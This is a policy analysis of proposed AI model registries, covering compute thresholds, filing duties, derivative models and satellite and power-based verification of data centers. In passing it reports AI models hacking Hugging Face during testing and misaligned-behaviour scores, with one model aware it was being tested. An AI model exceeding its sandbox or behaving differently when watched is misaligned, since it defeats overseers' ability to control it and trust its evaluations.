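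The current federal arrangement is voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made commitments under the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Those steps could help the companies learn more about their own models, but they don't give the government a list of those models.

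Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, would establish a form of licensing by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An agency with such powers would need to know which models exist, so it would probably keep a registry even if the law didn't call it one.

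### Which of these is a registry?

The EU's notification duty comes closest to a model registry. The law specifies who must file and by when, and a single office receives the filings and has to maintain a list. China also has an official list, but it lists services rather than models. Several services can run on the same model, and a model that no public service uses need not appear. China's system also works more like licensing, since in practice a company waits for its filing to be accepted before launching.

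California's release reports, by contrast, cover individual models and are open to the public, but each developer publishes its own. Anyone compiling a list would have to visit every developer's website, and would miss any developer that had published nothing.

None of the rules in the table requires a filing for every large training run. A company can train a model, decide against releasing it and use it for its own research without the model appearing on any official list. If a large developer had assessed the model's risks, California would receive a summary of them, but no entry for the model itself. Regulators in different countries also have no common identifier for checking that they are discussing the same model. None of the rules tracks how many copies of a model's weights exist or who has them. Biden's order came closest, with its questions about who owned the weights.

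### How much do developers disclose in practice?

It is unclear whether the EU has published its list of models with systemic risk. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's software agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could restrict or even recall models. But the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), which cites the German news site Heise. This refusal is surprising because customers can generally see which models a company offers them.

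Even a published list could have lawful gaps. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025, and the Commission may withhold trade secrets, which might include the existence of a model still in training. As with the UN Register, readers could not tell from a gap whether anyone had broken the rules.

The list could also become too long to be useful. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. The threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission had not committed to changing it. In February the Commission had also postponed work on the criteria for designating models by other means, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

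The training summaries are easier to check because they are public. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, assessed 39 summaries and reported 20 missing. If the 20 are in addition to the 39, companies had published about two thirds of the summaries the group expected. That share is well below the 85 percent of satellites that states have registered, but the duty to publish was only a year old, and the researchers had to judge for themselves which models needed a summary.

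That is hard in one of their examples, where OpenAI published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. OpenAI might not need a second summary if Luna is the base model for Sol, but outsiders don't know whether it is. Existing summaries can also leave out important things. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok, for example, does not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

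Evidence from California is thinner. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed SB 53 a year after it passed and considered many basic questions open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident reports. They support the law as a way of gathering evidence, but say California still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. The first year therefore shows that a state can start such a system, but gives little evidence of whether the reports are accurate.

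The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, is broader and does not depend on any law. It scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and to the companies covered. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least that year about their training data, their training computation and how people use their models. The first two are central fields in both registry proposals, which suggests that a registry would give governments information they can't find on company websites.

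More filings would not necessarily reveal how a company reached its conclusions. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a safety claim depends on decisions about what counts as safe, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. The AI Act does not require companies to disclose these as decisions. Two developers could therefore file similar test results even if one stopped testing as soon as its model passed and the other spent another month looking for failures. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to make them. A registry could fairly easily include a field for when testing ended and why.

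### What would it cost?

Critics worry that a registry would slow companies down and overload officials with paperwork. To limit these burdens, McKernon and colleagues would require only information that serves a stated purpose, most of which the developer should already have. They would also let countries recognize each other's registrations so that companies don't have to file the same information repeatedly.

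This answer is convincing for the largest models. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so a company that can afford one can also afford the paperwork. The answer is less convincing for the lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for dangerous fields. A run of that size takes a thousandth of the computation, which puts it within reach of a university laboratory with no compliance staff. Such laboratories would feel the burden most, and they may also be the developers a government knows least about.

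The government's capacity may be the tighter limit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 work on AI safety. If a few dozen models pass the EU threshold, the office has roughly one safety specialist per model to do everything from reading notifications to running tests. McKernon and colleagues would reply that governments acquire specialists by running a registry, which is why they want officials to run it instead of contractors. But governments have to compete with AI companies to hire these specialists.

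### Could a central database leak?

A database of every frontier model would be an attractive target for hackers. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that it could contain the locations of data centers, the names of people with access to a model, and test results that show how to get dangerous help from it. Competitors might also race harder if they saw how much computation a rival was using. Hackers have stolen sensitive government files before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of background-check records on more than 21 million people.

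Proponents reply that the registry would be confidential and highly secure, and would not hold the models or their training data, so a thief who broke in could learn about a model but not steal it. However, proponents also want the registry to be "minimal", which conflicts somewhat with their long list of fields. Detailed descriptions of a company's security, for example, would help officials spot careless developers but could also help thieves choose a target. One compromise would be to register the basic facts centrally and leave sensitive documents with the developer until officials ask for them, much as the EU does. Officials who needed the details in an emergency would have to wait for the company to send them.

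### Would registration lead to licensing?

Some opponents see a registry as the first step toward requiring permission to build AI. McKernon and colleagues deny that it is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and say that better information would let governments avoid unnecessary rules as well as write necessary ones.

Opponents of licensing have good reason to be wary, though, because proponents of a registry themselves present licensing as one of its uses. The same report lists licensing, restricted access to powerful models and mandatory off switches among the things a registry could make possible. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" for cases where policymakers and the public want licenses.

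Blocking a registry would not necessarily prevent licensing. The MONITOR Act would require government approval for advanced models, and its sponsor introduced it when no federal registry existed. Blocking a registry may even lead to broader restrictions, since lawmakers may restrict more when they know little about which models exist. Neither side has much evidence. The UN Register never became a licensing system, but that proves little because the UN has no power to impose licensing on the states that file.

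### False reassurance

A registry might also make people feel safer than they are. Hadfield and colleagues expect nearly all the developers who comply to be ones who mean no harm. They see this as an advantage, because a developer who avoids such an easy requirement would stand out and deserve a closer look. But, as with secret satellites, an evader stands out only if somebody already knows that its model exists. The requirement that customers use only registered models would help expose an unregistered model on the open market, but would do much less about one that a company or criminal group keeps to itself.

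McKernon and colleagues make the problem slightly worse by proposing a logo that registered models could display. They compare it to the padlock that web browsers show for secure sites, and suggest calling it a "stamp of approval". The padlock means only that the connection is encrypted, but many people took it to mean that the site was honest, and fraudulent sites can get one too. A registration logo would similarly show only that a developer had filed a form, possibly for a model that had done badly in its safety tests. A plain registration number would let customers check that a model was registered without suggesting that the government had approved it.

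## Which models or training runs should be registered, by whom and when?

An AI registry would probably work best if it covered every large developer and gave each of their models its own entry. The developer would send a short notice before a big training run and complete the entry when it first used the model, even if that was before release. One organization would be responsible for each entry until another accepted the duty in writing. A compute threshold would still help find developers that other tests miss, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that it no longer reliably identifies the most capable models.

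### Why satellites are easier to count

Satellites are launched at a known place and time, and other countries can usually see the launch. Each one then remains a single object, so satellites are rarely hard to count.

A developer trains a model in stages, tests intermediate versions, discards some of them, and often keeps changing the one that customers use, so no single event corresponds to a satellite's launch. The same base model can end up in a chatbot, a coding tool and several smaller models. Anyone who has the weights can copy them without outsiders noticing.

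Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, ran into these problems in 2025 when it tried to list every publicly disclosed model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It found 33, plus 22 more that it could not rule out. It labeled ten of the 33 "speculative". Where developers had published too little, Epoch estimated the computation from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known figures. It also didn't count variants of the same base model separately.

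A registry would remove much of this uncertainty, because developers know how much computation they used. It would still need a rule for when versions of a model count as separate models.

### Developer, training run or model?

The Registration Convention uses a launch to trigger the duty and an object as the entry. An AI registry could use any of three units for either purpose:

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
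|---|---|---|
| Developer | The companies with the most resources, including their unreleased work | Which models exist and who holds them; small firms that modify other companies' models |
| Training run | A large, expensive project that the developer plans in advance | Capability from later training, tools or longer reasoning; small runs that learn from a stronger model |
| Model | The thing that people test, sell, use or steal | Risks that arise during training; anything the developer doesn't yet consider a model |

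In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating developers rather than models. They want frontier AI laws to apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount, which they expect would cover five to ten firms in the United States. A spending test would not go out of date each time somebody found a cheaper way to train. Regulating the company would also address dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system or leaks a secret algorithm. And if a model develops dangerous properties, they think this will probably happen during training, before there is a finished product to regulate.

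This is a strong argument for basing the duty to register on the developer, but a weaker one for listing developers instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not object to rules about particular models within a company-based system. If a registry listed only companies, officials would know whom to contact but not which models to ask about, much as if the UN Register listed spacefaring countries but not their satellites.

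Recent spending figures support the developer test. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A company spending that much would exceed any plausible threshold, however efficient its training became. But the test would miss a small company that modified another developer's powerful model, and a large company might avoid registration by dividing its spending among subsidiaries unless the law counted them together.

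A registry can cover small companies by adding a second criterion based on the model. Under California's SB 53, most requirements apply only if the company passes the revenue test *and* the model passes the compute threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This spares small companies from costly duties, but it also means that a model is exempt from most requirements if either it or its company falls below the threshold. Registration costs much less than a full safety program, so a registry could require it when either test is met.

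### What compute thresholds miss

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, notes that these include models that advanced the frontier. California and New York both use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in defining frontier models, so by Anthropic's figures some of the most capable models of 2026 fall outside the definition.

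A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded the threshold. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a guess of about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for Mythos, based only on Anthropic's total supply of computing power. Outsiders can't determine whether the models exceeded the threshold, which is a fairly good reason to have the company file how much computing power it used.

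Training has changed since lawmakers chose these thresholds. Almost all training computation used to go into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on top of it. The extra training likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining computation. With that training and more time to reason, o1 scored 77 percent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o.

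A newer flagship model can take less computation to train than an older one. GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* explains. OpenAI probably used more computation on the whole GPT-5 project, including experiments, but a threshold that applies to single training runs doesn't count those experiments.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, creates another gap. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capability using 3 percent of the computation. If a registry counts only the small model's own training, it leaves out the large run that the small model depended on.

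Models can gain some capability after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main thresholds don't count computation at the time of use. In its hypothetical example, a capability that would normally take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model made repeated attempts or reasoned for longer. The figures are illustrative, but the effect is real. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving when they get far more computation per task than they used in training. Tools add further capability, so a coding product can be much more capable than the model alone.

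Even the amount of computation used in training is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run that it restarts from a saved copy, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. The EU counts computation used to generate data, while Biden's executive order did not. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and generating the data takes a quarter as much again. The total is 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the model exceeds the EU threshold only because the rule includes data generation. Companies close to a threshold would have a good reason to argue for excluding it.

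Thresholds can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). One response is to review the threshold regularly. California's Department of Technology, for example, must assess the state's definitions every year and recommend changes (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

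Another response is to tie the threshold to the largest run so far, which Kumar and Manning found would keep the number of covered models roughly stable. Anthropic's disclosure makes this less attractive. If a competitor of Anthropic completed a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the threshold were a tenth of that, most of the year's Claude models would no longer be covered.

Compute thresholds are best defended as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them only for finding models that deserve notification and a closer look. Epoch AI adds that developers allocate computation before training starts, that auditors can check it afterward, and that it is comparable across companies. Test scores lack the first of these advantages because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

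Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is a possible substitute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November 2026 as a basis for limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports figures that support this. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower (137 against 149) on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. A limit on loss could therefore stop GPT-4.5 but allow the more capable o3.

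Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for large developers. That seems a sensible number for a registry to combine with the spending test. Models that score close to the best registered ones on a combined index should also be registered, regardless of how much computation they used. Developers could deliberately score badly to avoid this, but their models would then be hard to sell.

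### Derivative models, copies and scattered runs

Requiring an entry for every derivative model would overwhelm the registry with hobbyists' small adjustments, but exempting all derivatives would let a developer avoid registering each new flagship model by describing it as a modification of the last one.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggested that a company modifying a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. This threshold is clear, but an outside company could have produced some of the biggest jumps in capability without reaching it. The extra training for o1 probably used well under a third. For R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much computation as pretraining and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition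 from 10 to 71 percent.

A registry could keep a rule based on computation and add one based on test results. Under the second rule, a modified model would need a new entry if its score on a combined index rose by more than, say, the usual gap between two of the developer's releases. Large developers already run such tests, but a small firm might not, so the second rule would work less well for outsiders who modify a model than for the company that made it.

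McKernon and colleagues propose family entries with full details only for the most capable model, which could hide differences in safety within a family. Anthropic put four of its recent models through the later stages of training together and scored them for misaligned behavior, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. The evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Still, a family entry with only Fable's results would have made the smaller models look safer than they were. Each model should have its own safety results, even if the family shares the rest of the entry.

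Nobody can count the copies of openly released weights, because the developer cannknow who has downloaded them or passed them on. One entry for the release should cover every unmodified copy. Anyone who modifies the weights would file only if the new model met one of the registry's tests. Ansari cites work by Williams and colleagues that also favors starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer before regulating those who modify its models.

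This leaves the risk that a small team starts from a capable open model. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open model was only six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities, so it would have been near the frontier that spring. McKernon and colleagues propose a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for dangerous fields, which would cover some of these teams, but not one that needed only a little extra training.

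A run can also be spread over several data centers. GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than one cluster could supply, according to an OpenAI engineer quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. If each data center reported only its own share, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP divided evenly among twelve sites would appear as twelve runs of about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, all below the EU threshold. The developer has to add up the shares and file once, listing the sites.

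### Who has to file?

Suppose an American company trains a model in a Norwegian data center owned by another company. A Japanese company then buys the finished weights and trains them further. Each of the three could argue that another should register the model. The American company has sold it, the data center's owner only rented out machines, and the Japanese company bought a model that already existed. Similar arguments left NSS-6, NSS-7 and many INTELSAT satellites unregistered.

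A default rule could prevent this. The organization that directs the training run would have to file, and would stay responsible until another organization accepted the duty in writing and the registry recorded the transfer. In the example, the American company files before the run. It remains responsible after the sale unless the Japanese company signs, so it has a reason to get the signature before handing over the weights. If the buyer trains the model further and the result counts as a new model under the registry's tests, the buyer must file for it.

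Some cases need more than this:

- **Commissioned models.** A ministry might choose a model's purpose and data while a laboratory chooses the method, so both could be said to direct the run. The law could then assign the duty to whoever signed the contract for the computers, or paid the largest share if there were several. That is a little arbitrary, but it gives an answer before training starts, which Article II of the Registration Convention does not.
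- **Foreign developers.** A developer abroad may have no duty to file. McKernon and colleagues describe the EU's chemicals registry, which covers importers as well as manufacturers. An AI registry could similarly require the first company that offers a foreign model in the country to register it.
- **Bankruptcy.** A company that no longer exists can't wait for a signature. Whoever acquires the weights should take on the duty automatically, and if nobody does, the administrators should have to delete them.
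- **Theft.** A thief will not sign anything. The developer should have to report the theft and keep the entry, but that should not make it liable for whatever the thief does.

The theft case is a reason to separate the duty to file from liability for harm. A government may hesitate to register a foreign company's satellite because registration brings jurisdiction and control. An AI company would have less reason to avoid registration if the entry determined only who must answer the registry's inquiries.

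The data center's owner could be responsible for registration instead, much as Jakhu and colleagues would give launch operators the primary duty to register satellites. The owner knows who the customer is and when the job runs, but may not know what the customer is training, and sees only its own part of a run spread across several data centers. It would be more useful for the owner to check that a run is registered. Some launch providers ask who will register a satellite, and the owner could similarly ask for a registration number before starting a very large job.

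### When should they file?

The time a run takes to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by the computing speed. With 100,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and 40 percent utilization (the share of that speed the run actually achieves), the time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is

10<sup>25</sup> / (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds,

or about 3 days. The same run passes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after about 29 days. Suppose it lasts 60 days, the company starts using the model the next day, and customers get it on day 150:

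| Filing point | Day | FLOP so far | What the developer can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before training | −14 | 0 | Planned size, sites and dates |
| At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3 | 10<sup>25</sup> | The same, with the actual start date |
| Two weeks after 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 17 | about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | The same, with early progress |
| At 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 29 | 10<sup>26</sup> | The same, with more progress |
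| First internal use | 61 | about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Final size and first test results |
| Release | 150 | at least 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Full test results and safeguards |

For this company, filing when the run reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP gives the government only 17 days less notice than filing two weeks before training. The company must have known from the start that it would cross that threshold. If the law allows two weeks to file after the crossing, more than a quarter of the run is over by the deadline. On a cluster ten times as fast, the run would pass even 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in three days.

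A laboratory with 5,000 of the same chips would take about 58 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and might not know at the start whether it would get there. A fair rule would require anyone who plans to cross the threshold to give notice before training, and anyone who crosses it unexpectedly to give notice when they do.

McKernon and colleagues propose registering models just before release. By then, the company in the example would have used its model for three months. Anthropic's figures show that this is realistic. An internal model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on the company's capability index, while Fable 5.2, its strongest released model in early December, scored 179.4. A November model that Anthropic was already using internally scored 186.3. A registry that required entries only at release would have had no entry for either internal model.

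Harm can also occur before release, as when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). "First internal use" should therefore include any test in which a model can run programs or might reach the internet, as well as everyday staff use.

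This favors having the developer file twice, with a notice of a few lines before training and a full entry at first internal use. On release, the developer would only need to confirm the entry and add any changes. One state already registers satellites in two steps, before and after launch. The first filing would miss models that become capable without a large training run, so covered developers should make the second filing for every model that matches or beats their best registered one, however little computation it took.

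### Fields that someone could check

To avoid another "general function" line, the registry should ask for facts that leave records behind:

| Field | What the developer enters | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, parent company, version number, fingerprint of the weights | Company records and the files themselves |
| Origin | Models that it modified, imitated or used to generate training data | Training logs and licenses |
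| Computation | Separate FLOP totals for pretraining, reinforcement learning and artificial data | Chip-hours and bills |
| Place and time | Every site, with start and end dates | Contracts and electricity use |
| Access | Internal, paid service or open weights; organizations that hold the weights | Access logs and public websites |
| Test results | Score, test version, tools allowed and computation per task | A repeat of the test |

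The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files that contain the weights. If two sets of files have the same code, they are almost certainly identical. But the code changes completely if anyone changes a single weight, so it can identify copies but not derivative models, which the origin field has to cover.

If a filing listed separate totals for computation, officials in different countries could apply their own counting rules to it. The test conditions matter because, if Tillman is right, a model's score with a little computation per task may be a poor guide to what it can do with a lot.

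These fields have precedents. McKernon and colleagues note that the US database of medical devices gives each device an identifier with its model and version, and that laboratories holding dangerous pathogens must disclose who has access to them. A list of who holds the weights would be much more sensitive than a vague statement of purpose, so the registry might ask only which organizations hold them and let the developer keep the names of individuals.

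Some useful facts describe a developer as a whole rather than any one model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A registry could list these on a page for each developer, along with large experiments that never became a model.

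### What should force an update?

The twice-yearly check that McKernon and colleagues propose is a useful backstop, and more than the Registration Convention requires. But a model's theft could go unrecorded for up to six months between checks, so certain events, such as theft, should require a separate update.

Major retraining should require an update to the registration if it meets the criteria for a new model or makes the filed test results clearly wrong. A developer that adjusts its model every week would not have to file every week, but it would have to compare the current version with the registered one, so that small changes could not add up to a large one without an update. New tools or much more computation per task should also require an update if they raise the model's scores by as much as major retraining would.

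Both parties to a transfer should have to submit matching filings before the weights move. Recording the transfer only after both filings arrive would avoid duplicates like the two entries for SPOT-7. The sale of a whole company should also count as a transfer, since control of the weights may change even if they stay on the same computers.

Theft of model weights needs the shortest deadline, perhaps 24 hours after the developer has good reason to suspect it, with details to follow. The first report should be confidential, because an announcement could tell other criminals that the weights are for sale. The developer should also have to keep its access logs, because without them an investigator might never learn how much the thief had copied. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify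 what evidence they must keep.

Retirement is harder to define for a model than for a satellite. A satellite that has burned up in the atmosphere is gone, but a company can stop selling a model and keep the weights for years. The registry entry should therefore record whether the developer has withdrawn the model from service, stored it or deleted it. A developer can never fully retire weights it has released openly, so their entry should stay open even if the developer stops supporting them.

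### Burden and changing plans

The news report on Anthropic's figures names at least ten Claude models from 2026, three of them unreleased. At two filings per model, Anthropic would submit about twenty a year, plus updates, which is little work for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing. If ten developers did the same, officials would receive about four filings a week. They could read that many, but they would need far more staff to check them properly. Filing would be harder for a startup that meets one of the tests with a single model, but it would file only once or twice a year.

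The better objection to early filing is that plans change. Anthropic announced in late November 2026 that it would delay the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Other runs fail, move to another site or turn out larger than expected. McKernon and colleagues are right that early filings are less reliable, so officials should treat planned figures as estimates.

A short notice can still work when plans change if the law treats it as a statement of current plans. The developer might have to amend it only if the start moved by more than a month, the planned computation doubled or another site was added to the run. Anthropic's delay would have meant changing one date. The notice would expire if the run did not start within six months, so the registry would not fill up with models that nobody trained. A developer could still file notices for runs it did not intend to start,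 to mislead a competitor that might see the registry, but it would have to explain to officials why so many of its notices had expired.

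## Can outsiders check what AI developers file?

Outsiders can check part of an AI filing. They can use satellite images and public permits to estimate a large data center's computing capacity and to notice when a company badly overstates a site's size. They can't see what the chips inside are doing, so they can't list training runs the way trackers list satellites. Checking a particular filing takes help from the developer, its cloud provider or its staff. Researchers have tested most of the technical methods for such checks only on small models, single chips or simulated data.

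### Measuring a data center from above

Epoch AI's database of AI data centers is the closest equivalent to a public satellite catalog. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually learn of a site from the news, a company or another database, and then look for it in satellite images. An AI data center can look like a warehouse, but it has large cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

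The cooling units are the best guide to size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Researchers count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is what the computers themselves draw. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

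Most estimates are less precise than that. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. This range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned the model on the same data. Epoch more cautiously claims that an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch's model first gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which can each house tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

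Permits help correct such mistakes. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need a permit that states the number of generators and how powerful they are. But plans change after a company gets its permit, and many governments publish less than American ones. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch found six sources whose figures for each building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

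Researchers disagree about how much such images can show. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's argument from late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The report accepts that nobody can see chips through a roof but finds images valuable as an independent check. At sites in Memphis and in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, it found inconsistencies between company announcements and what was on the ground. Epoch's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power but right about chips, since Epoch usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

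Images can also show whether a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Chinese site building by building, using parked cars, water vapor above the cooling towers, and the colored smears that spinning fans leave in an image. Epoch estimates the site's power at 170 MW since August 2026. One of the site's three zones lacks the cooling that AI chips need, so that zone probably does ordinary computing.

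The main weakness of this method is incomplete coverage. On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The database lacks many smaller sites and some that no news report has mentioned.

### One claim that images contradicted

In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2, xAI's new data center in Memphis, had reached one gigawatt. Epoch's images showed that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little for one gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

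SpaceX, which now includes xAI, later gave its own figures in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes figures from the filing of about 210 MW for a first cluster and 220 MW for a second, which Epoch matches to October 2025 and April 2026. If those dates are right, the chips running in January needed about a fifth of the power Musk had claimed. The site did approach a gigawatt by June, when Epoch put it at 946 MW.

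Epoch updated its page after the S-1 appeared, so the close agreement on later stages is weaker evidence. But the January estimate came before the S-1, and the company's own numbers support it. SpaceX also had good reason to be more careful in the S-1 than Musk was in public, because misleading investors is illegal. A registry could use filings like the S-1 to check what developers tell it.

### What a 150-megawatt site could have done

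Suppose the evidence shows that a site can draw 150 MW. An Nvidia H100 chip uses 700 W. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which gives about 1.4 kW. At a rounder 1.5 kW per chip, the site holds about 100,000 chips. If each can perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and achieves 40 percent of that, then in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform

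100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The true figure could be well above or below this. Epoch says large runs usually achieve 30 to 50 percent utilization. If the power estimate is also off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range is 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 5.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A wrong guess about the chips would widen it further, because computing capacity per megawatt varies between sites. By Epoch's figures, Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1,180 H100s per megawatt and Horinger only about 480.

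Even an exact total for the site's computing would not show how it was used. The owner could have trained one very large model, trained about thirty models near the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or trained nothing and used every chip to answer customers' questions.

The company using a data center can change as well. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis. SpaceX's AI division still owned the chips. Colossus 2 has several users at once. According to the S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model there while renting capacity to Anthropic. Without such documents, an outsider looking at the roof could not tell which company was using the chips inside.

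Observation of this kind can show that a filing overstates the compute used. If a developer reported performing 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at the 150 MW site in 90 days, officials would know that something was wrong. But a developer that wants to avoid a threshold will understate its compute, and observation can rarely expose this because almost any low figure is compatible with a large building.

### Does the electricity show what the chips are doing?

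Outsiders can learn little more from a monthly electricity bill than from an image. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), but a busy site that serves customers also uses a lot of power. Epoch AI finds that data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

A faster meter could reveal much more, because power use during training rises and falls in a regular cycle. About once a second, all the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, has no such regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a way to find the training cycle in simulated readings from a meter on a whole facility. The method, borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches,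 can follow the cycle as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

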